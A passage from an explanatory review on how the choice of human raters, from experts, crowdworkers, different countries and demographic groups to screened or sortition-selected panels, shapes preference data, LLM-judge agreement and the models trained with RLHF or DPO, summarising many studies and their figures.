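The shifts in win rates are better evidence of a real difference between the groups than the reversals are. The typical shift was 1.9 points, compared with about one point if every disagreement were a coin toss and the six models appeared equally often. The two groups may differ somewhat in taste, although a few prolific raters or the rule for divided groups could have produced the same shifts.

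Even if experts and crowdworkers produce the same ranking of models, training on their ratings could give different results. The ranking depends only on each model's average, but a reward model has to learn which reply is better for each kind of prompt. Suppose experts preferred cautious replies about medicine and blunt ones about law, while crowdworkers preferred the reverse. A model that was cautious about everything could win equally often with both groups, yet reward models trained on their ratings would learn opposite preferences about medicine. Random reversals matter less because training, like ranking, partly averages them out. Jha only conjectures that reward models are affected, but experiments that train the same model on ratings from different pools can test this directly.

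### Whom LLM judges agree with

Jha did test one use that depends on individual verdicts. Developers often justify an LLM judge by how often it agrees with people, so the choice of people matters. Three openly available models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google, each judged 2,500 MultiPref pairs with the replies in both orders. On pairs where a model gave the same verdict in both orders, all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points.

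The cause of the judges' lean towards the crowd is unknown. Jha first suspected that noise in the ratings was hiding part of the effect. If so, the more consistent judges should have leaned more towards the crowd, but they leaned less, and he withdrew the explanation. The judges may have picked up crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but he could not test this. The lean is also small compared with the judges' other faults. For example, swapping the order of the two replies reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45% of pairs.

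Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found a wider gap in dietetics and clinical psychology. GPT-4 chose the same reply as dietitians 64% of the time and as clinical psychologists 60% of the time, but it agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both fields. Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four points, equivalent to one of the 25 prompts used in each field.

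The experts' explanations suggest why they disagreed with GPT-4. One psychologist objected strongly to a reply that told someone, from a few vague symptoms, what disorder they probably had. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed replies as clearer, while the experts worried that too much information would overwhelm a patient.

LLM judges don't always agree with crowdworkers, though. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a labelling task in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 matched the experts' labels much better than crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, so there was little shared judgment for a model to match.

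### Differences of knowledge and differences of taste

The reversal is much clearer in creative writing than in MultiPref because many more people judged. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors. They then showed pairs of excerpts, without saying who wrote them, to 28 readers with a master's degree in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers judged the AI's writing to be better. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which experts chose the human text for quality 82.7% of the time and lay judges 44.0%.

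The reversal disappeared after Chakrabarty and his co-authors trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI's excerpts for quality, by an estimated 58% among trained readers and 70% among general readers. The extra training had removed habits such as clichés, which had put off the trained readers much more than the general ones. The trained readers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, so their own study had evidently given them a shared standard. But no fact makes that standard correct, so the two groups differ in taste, even if people acquire the trained readers' taste by studying.

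In medicine, the rater's knowledge matters more, though it does not always change which answer they prefer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced rater and an expert compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced rater in 33% and the expert in 56%. Yet each rater preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. The physicians' answers were so much better that a rater could miss many errors and still choose correctly.

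Missed errors matter more when the wrong answer looks attractive. In an early comparison, *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers rated short answers with several major factual errors almost as highly as short correct ones, while experts usually caught the errors. Experts may also have checked more carefully, so part of their advantage could come from effort rather than knowledge.

Doctors' preferences can also differ by rank. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared case assessments by an AI system called AMIE with those by doctors. Trainee eye doctors preferred AMIE's text 67% of the time, more senior fellows 55% and consultants 36%. A developer who hired trainees would therefore get a different winner from one who hired consultants, though both could say that eye doctors had rated the replies. We can't tell from the preferences alone whether the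 consultants noticed mistakes or wanted a different style.

Patients and doctors sometimes want different things from a reply even when they agree on the facts. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that the ChatGPT replies physicians scored as more accurate were harder for laypeople to understand, though it used only ten laypeople and five physicians. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, found that patients compared AI with having no information, while physicians compared it with good clinical care.

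*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also reports a mismatch. Laypeople were most satisfied with AI's answers about the heart, while clinicians rated its answers about hormones and diabetes highest. But laypeople's average satisfaction was 4.09 out of 5 for the heart and 4.00 for hormones and diabetes, a difference well within the margin of error.

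Legal experts also have to use judgment when they apply legal tests that a layperson might not know. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three legal experts decided which posts someone could be prosecuted for in Italy and the UK. Even the two who agreed most reached only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts differed over how likely a post was to incite violence and where defamation ends and hate speech begins.

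*Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that laypeople were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers when they didn't know the source. The paper notes that lawyers tend to hedge. Lawyers did not rate the same advice, so it is unclear whether the lay readers were misled or wanted a plainer recommendation.

Values explain more of the difference between experts and crowdworkers when they judge hate speech and offensive content. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), crowdworkers' agreement with expert labels for misogynistic tweets depended on the workers' political leaning. The crowd's majority differed from the experts' label on 34% of examples in *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. These experts worked in-house and wrote the guidelines for raters, so disagreeing with them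 may only mean departing from the company's policy.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) draws on Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) to suggest that crowdworkers, who lack training, may label more posts as hate speech than experts do because they react to individual words. But the 2021 paper's survey of past work lists feminist and anti-racism activists, content moderators and linguistics students among the people researchers have hired as experts, and choosing activists over moderators is partly a choice of values.

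### When the experts disagree

A developer who hires experts still has to choose which ones. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how much this choice matters in mental health. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

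The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or error. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and here they ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply stated the limits of what an AI can do. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit disorder, but only by 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale.

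In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the user would feel understood and go on to seek help. The psychiatrist who focused most on cultural context gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Jafari and colleagues conclude that experts disagree because they hold different clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds.

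The interviews support this explanation, but the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits. It also didn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was, because no one scored the same reply twice. Differences in strictness matter less for preference pairs than for scores, because a psychiatrist who marks every reply a point lower than a colleague would still choose the same reply from every pair. The three would probably agree on more preference pairs than these correlations suggest.

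On a similar task, other clinicians agreed much more than the three psychiatrists did. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three judging each one. Their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, while the psychiatrists reached 0.15 on a version of the same measure. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians using an earlier, less clear scoring guide from the same project gave matching ratings only 36 to 48% of the time.

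The clinicians all worked for one company and received feedback on their agreement as they went. Their guide also required them to mark a chatbot down for failing to remind users that it was an AI, the issue that had divided the psychiatrists. Their higher agreement may therefore come more from the rules than from a shared clinical outlook.

### Screening as a change of pool

Developers also change the pool when they remove raters. OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its researchers. Some other teams have removed raters who disagreed with their fellow raters, as *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found in three datasets. A common score of rater quality is higher for people who agree with the rest, according to *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024). Sometimes teams deliberately select raters by their values. *CrowdWorkSheets*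 (2022), a guide to documenting how a dataset was made, gives the example of a team that rejected anyone who did not label certain tweets as toxic.

Removing people who contradict themselves seems more neutral. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports many such contradictions. One rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to another wording.

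Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. They split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew panels of five and took the majority's view, counting scores above 50 as votes for harmful.

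The counts in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. Using only the consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150, but a developer who removes inconsistent raters causes only the first 17 changes. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so verdicts on ordinary prompts should flip less often. Some verdicts might flip with any random half of the raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

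There is stronger evidence that screening shifts the pool in one direction. The consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. This may partly reflect how the researchers defined consistency. They compared how much a person's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random prompts. By this measure, someone who considers every question about self-harm dangerous is more consistent than someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods, even if the second person would give exactly the same scores again. Removing raters who make such distinctions leaves a stricter pool that judges more by topic.

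A developer might not notice the change. Age, gender, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined hardly predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so the pool could look the same on those traits after the screening, and weighting by them would not undo the change. The researchers also suggest giving raters a few items twice, which checks for carelessness more directly. But a rater who finds two replies equally good may choose differently each time without being careless, so a developer would need to let raters record a tie before removing anyone on this basis.

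## Raters from different countries and social groups

Developers who want a more varied rater pool can most easily recruit by country, age, gender and ethnicity, because online platforms often record these traits. The effect of this variety on the ratings depends on how much groups differ from one another relative to how much people differ within each group.

### PRISM

The foundational dataset for this question is PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, which also supplied MultiPref's raters. In the UK and the US, they aimed for at least 300 people each, with the same mix of age, gender and ethnicity as the census. The final samples still differed somewhat from the census, and the researchers corrected part of the difference. Elsewhere they ran 33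 separate national studies, with quotas that kept European and North American workers from dominating. Overall, PRISM's participants still skew white, Western and educated.

Each rater held six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the rater scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Raters received no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

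Raters from different regions asked about different topics and ranked the models differently. Americans raised abortion more often than people from any other region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US raters, a small Llama model from Meta was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B, a French model, was seven places higher in Africa.

These shifts are weaker evidence than they look. The regions outside the UK and the US had at most about 900 raters between them, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings of the top ten models were unstable even with samples of 100 people. Rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. A model's rank in a region may therefore partly reflect what people there chose to ask. But individuals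 still differed when they asked the same thing, such as whether God exists.

### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test what happens when one group chooses for everyone. They repeatedly drew a panel from the census-matched sample and selected the model that the panel rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited the wider population, by its average rating and by how often people chose its replies over the others they saw.

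In the US, larger panels chose better models for the population, across sizes from 10 to 100. Panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population than mixed panels of 100. Compared with those mixed panels, panels of 100 white raters seemed to choose better models for the population as a whole but worse ones for people who were not white. One likely reason is that white people make up most of the population, so its average rating mainly reflects their tastes. A developer who checked only that average would prefer the all-white panel.

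No panel could have pleased most people. When the best model for the US appeared with three others, people chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The test also involved no training, only a choice among 21 finished models, so a small difference in taste either changed a panel's choice completely or had no effect.

### Five countries with similar tastes

A much larger survey found surprisingly little difference between countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's adult population by age, gender, education and region.

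The survey used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, equality and a say in decisions.

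Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast. Every prompt came with four replies. For most prompts, two replies leaned towards opposite ends of one of these scales and a third was balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model.

In all five countries, people's choices centred on the balanced replies and spread widely over both scales. The spread looked much the same in each country, so the scales that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them here. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts were too ordinary. That survey covers God, abortion and national pride, and few people consider national pride when choosing a reply to a question about productivity. For prompts like these, recruiting more widely within one country may add as much variety in values as recruiting in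 a second country.

However, this analysis left out every case in which someone chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Careless answering could explain part of the gap, since someone who clicked at random would choose the default 25% of the time. Translation could also contribute, since most people outside the US read text translated from English. The gap may also reflect differences in taste that the two scales don't measure.

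### When all the replies are alike

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to place the replies on the two scales. In English, almost all the models gave secular-rational and self-expression replies. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range that these replies covered. The replies leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies.

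This uniformity limits what a model can learn from any pool of raters. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, religious raters have to choose between them on tone or length, and the preference pairs contain no information about faith even if more religious raters are hired.

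The problem is common because developers usually produce the replies for a comparison by running a model several times. When the researchers generated four replies to a prompt this way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time.

Their remedy is to have one model write all four replies together and instruct it to "represent diverse values". The replies in a set then tend to differ from one another. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose to 53%.

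To test whether this helps training, the researchers prepared three sets of replies to PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the reply closest to one value. They then trained models on these choices and measured how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's replies closer to that value than the original model's. A result of 50% means training had no effect. The table gives the results for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B.

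| Value the choices favoured | Replies from one model run four times | PRISM's replies from 21 models | Replies written together to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The simulated raters were as one-sided as possible, yet with ordinary replies they hardly moved the model towards traditional or survival values. Using 21 models helped a little, but much less than asking one model for varied replies. Real raters disagree with each other and also care about other things, so they would presumably move the model even less.

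The remedy's results varied, ranging from 55% to 96% across the methods that retrain the model. Showing the smaller model ten examples of preferred replies, without retraining it, left it at 43% for survival values. GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested the remedy on only two scales. Their evidence that uniform replies block learning is stronger than their evidence that this remedy would work for every kind of value.

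### Rating by personal opinion

Zhang and colleagues used their remedy to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. It has 3,603 raters, with 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the US, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same set of replies.

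A section of the instructions headed "Personal Opinion Only" told raters to ignore what the company or other people might value. Differences between countries should therefore show up more clearly in this dataset than in one whose raters followed detailed rules, as InstructGPT's did. The project removed more than 350 people for failing attention tests and other quality checks, not for holding unusual preferences.

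The researchers wanted raters who matched the people in each country who use generative AI, but a cross-section proved difficult to recruit, even at $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of the raters were male and 74% were under 35. In France, half had at least some postgraduate education. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All raters also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the staff who checked the work read explanations in English.

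The researchers therefore used an algorithm designed for selecting citizens' assemblies to pick a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity came close to their targets. They could not also balance education. Young, educated English speakers in Brazil and Italy may have more in common than Brazilians and Italians in general, so comparing these pools could understate national differences.

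### The same items in different countries

In other datasets, people in several countries judge the same items, mostly for safety or offensiveness. In DICES, raters in the US and India judged the safety of the same 990 chatbot conversations. *SimBench* (2025) describes a group of 173 raters, balanced by gender and country, with about 72 answers to each question.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed DICES and seven similar datasets. Of 1,062 candidates, they found that only these eight recorded both where raters came from and other traits such as age and gender. They separated how harmful each item seemed in general from how strict each rater was, then tested whether a rater's cultural zone (a group of countries with similar values) helped to explain strictness.

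Raters' culture was linked to their ratings in six of the eight datasets, but on average it accounted for only about 5% of the differences between raters. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity together accounted for about the same. Most of the effect of culture remained after controlling for those traits, so balancing a pool of raters by age and gender does not also balance it by culture.

This 5% measures only whether people from one zone are stricter in general, which matters less for preference pairs than for scores. It also misses disagreements that go in opposite directions on different items. For example, none of the eight raters from more secular countries objected to an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, while all five from more traditional countries did.

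Saakyan and colleagues counted such cases by dividing countries into four groups, based on their position on Inglehart and Welzel's two scales, and looking for items that probably only one group's majority would call unsafe. These items made up between 11% and 14% of each of the four largest datasets that allowed the comparison. With a stricter threshold for "probably", the share fell to about 3% overall.

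Some of these cases must be due to chance, because a group needed only three ratings to be counted. Suppose two panels of five are drawn from the same population, in which a fifth of people consider an item unsafe. Under the looser rule, the item would count as unsafe for only one panel about 9% of the time, or about 30% of the time if the population were evenly split. In CREHate, a set of social media posts rated in five countries, 11% of items met the looser rule, although cultural zone explained less than 0.5% of the differences in strictness.

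DICES gives better evidence, because many more people from each country judged every conversation. Indian raters found 107 of the 990 conversations unsafe that American raters did not, and American raters found 23 unsafe that Indian raters did not. If the two groups had been equally strict, chance would have produced roughly equal numbers. A developer who relied only on the Americans would therefore have passed 107 conversations, about a tenth of the total, that most of the Indian raters probably considered unsafe.

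Developers can't yet fill such gaps by having a model imitate the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues tried four models, and on the dataset with raters from all four groups, none reliably did better than labeling every item unsafe. Models trained for the purpose were more useful for finding items likely to divide the groups, which a developer could then send to human raters.

### Country, language and platform

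A difference between two countries' ratings may come from the raters' culture, the language they worked in or the way the researchers found them. PRISM used the same language and platform in every country, so it reached only English-speaking crowdworkers. Zhang and colleagues' survey used one polling company and national samples, but the language varied by country. In India, half the participants chose to read the replies in Hindi and half in English, so the two groups probably also differ in education and region.

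Language can matter even within one country. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across cultures, had three raters judge each reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Korean raters scored over 0.9 for replies to English prompts but only about 0.5 for replies to Korean prompts. They may notice more shades of meaning in their own language, but the replies to Korean prompts were also different texts, which may have been harder to judge.

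Language also affects which replies raters can choose from. When Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to write an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the English reply emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi reply emphasised free access, accuracy and saving time. Two groups of raters with the same preferences could therefore give different ratings because they saw different replies.

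The platform affects who counts as coming from a country. Saakyan and colleagues warn that people with several nationalities may report whichever one pays best, so they preferred to use country of birth or longest residence. Rating work may also be a modest side income in one country and a good job in another, so it may attract different kinds of people in each. Using a single platform, as PRISM did, does not remove this problem.

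### What demographic labels predict

The main objection to recruiting raters by country or social group is that these labels predict an individual's ratings poorly. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a model to predict the ratings of people who were not in its training data. For each person, the model received either no information, all the recorded demographic traits, a sample of the person's other ratings, or a value profile. Another model wrote the value profile, a short description of what the person seems to care about, from that same sample of ratings.

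| What people judged | Nothing known | Demographics | Value profile | Person's other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey questions (OpinionQA) | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| UK opinion statements, seven options | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| Choice between two replies (PRISM) | 56.6% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.0% |

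The figures are the share of ratings the model predicted correctly. Demographics made almost no difference for hate speech or DICES. The UK and PRISM figures come from fewer than 10,000 ratings each, so differences of two or three points could be noise. PRISM is the only one of the five in which people chose between replies, so there is the least evidence for the kind of judgment that matters most in training.

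OpinionQA is the exception, mostly because of political ideology. Ideology alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%, while sex, race and region each left it between 51.9% and 52.5%. Ideology is closer to a value than to a typical demographic trait. A developer collecting ratings on political topics would therefore learn more by asking prospective raters about their politics than by asking their age.

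Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters by value profile. In DICES, sorting raters into just two groups captured 60% of what the model could learn from people's other ratings. One group tolerated offensive language and looked at intent, while the other reacted strongly to hostility and possible harm. When the researchers used four groups, each had a similar mix of ages, genders, ethnicities and countries. A pool of raters could therefore match the census and still contain too many people who tolerate offensive language. But a value profile requires some ratings from each person, so a developer could use profiles to recruit raters only after a trial round.

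### Small differences in close cases

Knowing a rater's country did not help predict their DICES ratings, yet Indian and American majorities differed on many conversations. Both can be true because a small difference between groups can produce opposite majorities without making individual ratings much easier to predict. If 45% of Americans and 55% of Indians call a conversation unsafe, the majorities disagree, but a guess based on country would still be wrong for 45% of people. On most conversations, both groups lean the same way, so knowing the country does not change the best guess.

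Training enlarges small majorities, so a difference between groups can matter even when it is too small to help predict individuals' choices. Suppose raters in one country choose reply X over reply Y 52% of the time and raters in another choose it 48% of the time. Knowing a rater's country raises the share of correct guesses about their choice only from 50% to 52%. But with the default β of 0.1 and a model that starts with equal odds, the ideal model would give X 69% of the time after training on the first country's ratings and 31% after training on the second's.

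This reply to the objection works only for close pairs. The small differences also have to be in the same direction across many prompts, as the stricter safety ratings from India were, or training will tend to average them out. A slight but consistent preference for cautious replies could shift a model's behaviour on every topic where caution conflicts with helpfulness, even though nobody could guess a rater's country from a single rating.

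## Training the same model on different pools of raters

Researchers can test whether training enlarges the differences between raters by training copies of one model on ratings from different pools and comparing how the copies behave. In a clean test, the pools judge the same replies and supply equal amounts of data. Researchers also need to train copies on two random halves of a single pool, because any two sets of ratings will produce slightly different models. None of the available experiments meets all of these conditions.

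### Women and men, liberals and conservatives

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a clean test of how the choice of raters affects a model. The researchers recruited 1,095 raters through Prolific, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each rater judged five replies, drawn at random from a set of 1,761, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, which produced 27,375 ratings in total.

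All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile questions, such as why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The researchers generated the replies with a model that had no safety filters, and they sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The replies therefore expressed different values, unlike the uniform replies that Zhang and colleagues found to prevent learning.

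The paper reports that men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. That figure compares odds, so if half of the women called a reply toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. On the same basis, if half of liberals called a reply emotionally aware, 56% of conservatives would, and if half of White raters did, 59% of Black raters would. German and American raters did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and the researchers did not train separate models for the two countries.

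They then used DPO to train copies of seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each copy on a single group's ratings. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' replies for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. For emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than copies trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than copies trained on Black raters'. Each of these two differences means GPT-4o-mini counted about five more replies in every hundred as emotionally aware. Switching groups changed only the quality that the groups had rated. For example, switching from men's to women's toxicity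 ratings had no clear effect on emotional awareness.

These effects are much smaller than the 38-point difference between models in the earlier two-country example, but that example used a close pair of replies, and the two groups preferred different ones. The scores here are averages over many prompts, and women and men probably agreed about which reply was worse for most prompts.

The effects are unlikely to be random variation in the models' answers, but they could reflect which individuals happened to sign up. All seven models learned from the same raters, so a few unusual people could have shifted all seven in the same direction. The study had only 138 Black raters, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues report no comparison between two random groups of this size, so we don't know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

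### Why generous raters produced lower-scoring models

Conservative and Black raters rated the replies as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues attribute this to basic differences in how groups judge harm and emotional quality. They do not explain how training on higher ratings leads to models that score lower.

Generous ratings can have this effect if they narrow the gap between good and bad replies, but adding a point to every reply should not, because it leaves the preference pairs unchanged. Suppose liberals give a warm reply 4 and a dismissive one 2, while conservatives give both a 4. The model then learns to prefer the warm reply from the liberals' ratings and learns nothing about that pair from the conservatives'. Men's lower toxicity ratings could work the same way, because a model learns less about avoiding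 rude replies from raters who don't mark them as rude.

The other likely explanation is the scoring. GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores to replies it rated as more emotionally aware, and its standard may be closer to that of liberal and White raters. In that case, the models trained on liberal and White ratings would score higher even if each group's model suited that group best. Two human experts checked 50 of the scored replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but two people can't represent the groups being compared. A better test would have Black and White raters judge replies from the models trained on each group's ratings, without knowing which model wrote which reply.

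Until someone does this, it is risky to call the higher scores improvements, as the paper does. By that standard, leaving out Black raters could count as improving a model's emotional awareness, which is the opposite of what Ali and colleagues recommend. The experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of raters changes the model than that any one group's ratings improve it.

### Who rates and how their ratings are combined

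The same study also varied other parts of the process while using all the raters. The table compares the effects on toxicity. Where it gives two figures, each is the change from the untrained model, so a more negative number means the replies became less toxic.

| What changed | Toxicity change with each option | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | not given separately | 0.035 |
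| Five-point scale or two-point | −0.242 or −0.198 | 0.044 |
| All ratings kept or majority vote | −0.242 or −0.158 | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, another training method | −0.159 or −0.020 | 0.139 |
| All ratings kept or only unanimous ones | −0.242 or −0.039 | 0.203 |

Switching from majority vote to keeping every rating changed toxicity more than twice as much as switching from male to female raters. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement between raters carries useful information, and that majority voting suppresses minority views. A simpler explanation is that majority voting works badly with about three raters per reply and five possible ratings. Three raters will often give three different answers, and when they did, the researchers picked one at random. Majority voting reduced toxicity only slightly more than using one rater's answer for each reply, which reduced it by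 0.146.

Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, with a reduction of 0.229. Averaging also leaves only one rating per reply, so the advantage of keeping every rating does not seem to come from having more data. A lack of data could explain the result for unanimous ratings, however, because raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, which left a small set.

For toxicity, the raters' gender mattered less than several technical choices. The gender difference of 0.035 is about a seventh of the effect of training on everyone's toxicity ratings. The pool mattered more for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's ratings raised that score by 0.083, and the difference between liberals and conservatives was 0.049, more than half as much. The study did not test how the aggregation rule affects emotional awareness, so it doesn't show whether the pool or the rule matters more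 there.

### Choosing raters by lottery

Ali and colleagues compared groups that a developer would rarely use alone. A more realistic choice is between using everyone who signed up and selecting a pool that resembles the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this choice in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, using 57,750 preference pairs from the PRISM ratings of 1,394 people.

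Their method is sortition, which citizens' assemblies use to choose members. They set quotas for a panel to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share could be off by up to a tenth, so a category with 20% of adults had to make up 18% to 22% of the panel. The largest panel that PRISM's raters could fill under these rules had 145 members. The quotas applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and of people over 65 but too few women over 65.

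Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, so the researchers chose among them by a lottery designed with a procedure called LEXIMIN. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then raises the second-lowest as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and so on through the pool. Raters with the same recorded traits end up with the same chance.

Suppose a pool has eight graduates and two people without a degree, and a panel of four must contain two of each. Both people without a degree must be on every panel, so their chance of selection is 100%. A lottery could meet the quotas by always picking the same two graduates, which would leave the other six with no chance. LEXIMIN gives each graduate a 25% chance.

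Training on one panel discards most of the data. The panel that Sana and colleagues drew had supplied only 5,737 of the 57,750 preference pairs, so they also tried a weighted version, which keeps all the raters and weights each one by their chance of selection. In the example, the two people without a degree would each have a weight of 1 and the eight graduates would each have a weight of 0.25, so each group would have half of the total weight, as on the panel.

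The two versions are closely related. Training tries to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the raters' choices. Let L_i be the average loss on rater i's pairs, π_i the rater's chance of selection and k the size of the panel. The loss for one panel is the sum of its members' losses divided by k. Over many draws, rater i is on a fraction π_i of the panels, so the average loss over all panels is

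(1/k) × sum over all raters of π_i × L_i

The raters' chances of selection add up to k because every panel has exactly k members. The formula is therefore the average of all the raters' losses, weighted by their chances of selection. The weighted version minimises this average, so in effect it trains on every possible panel at once and avoids the randomness of drawing just one.

### Testing the panel's advantage

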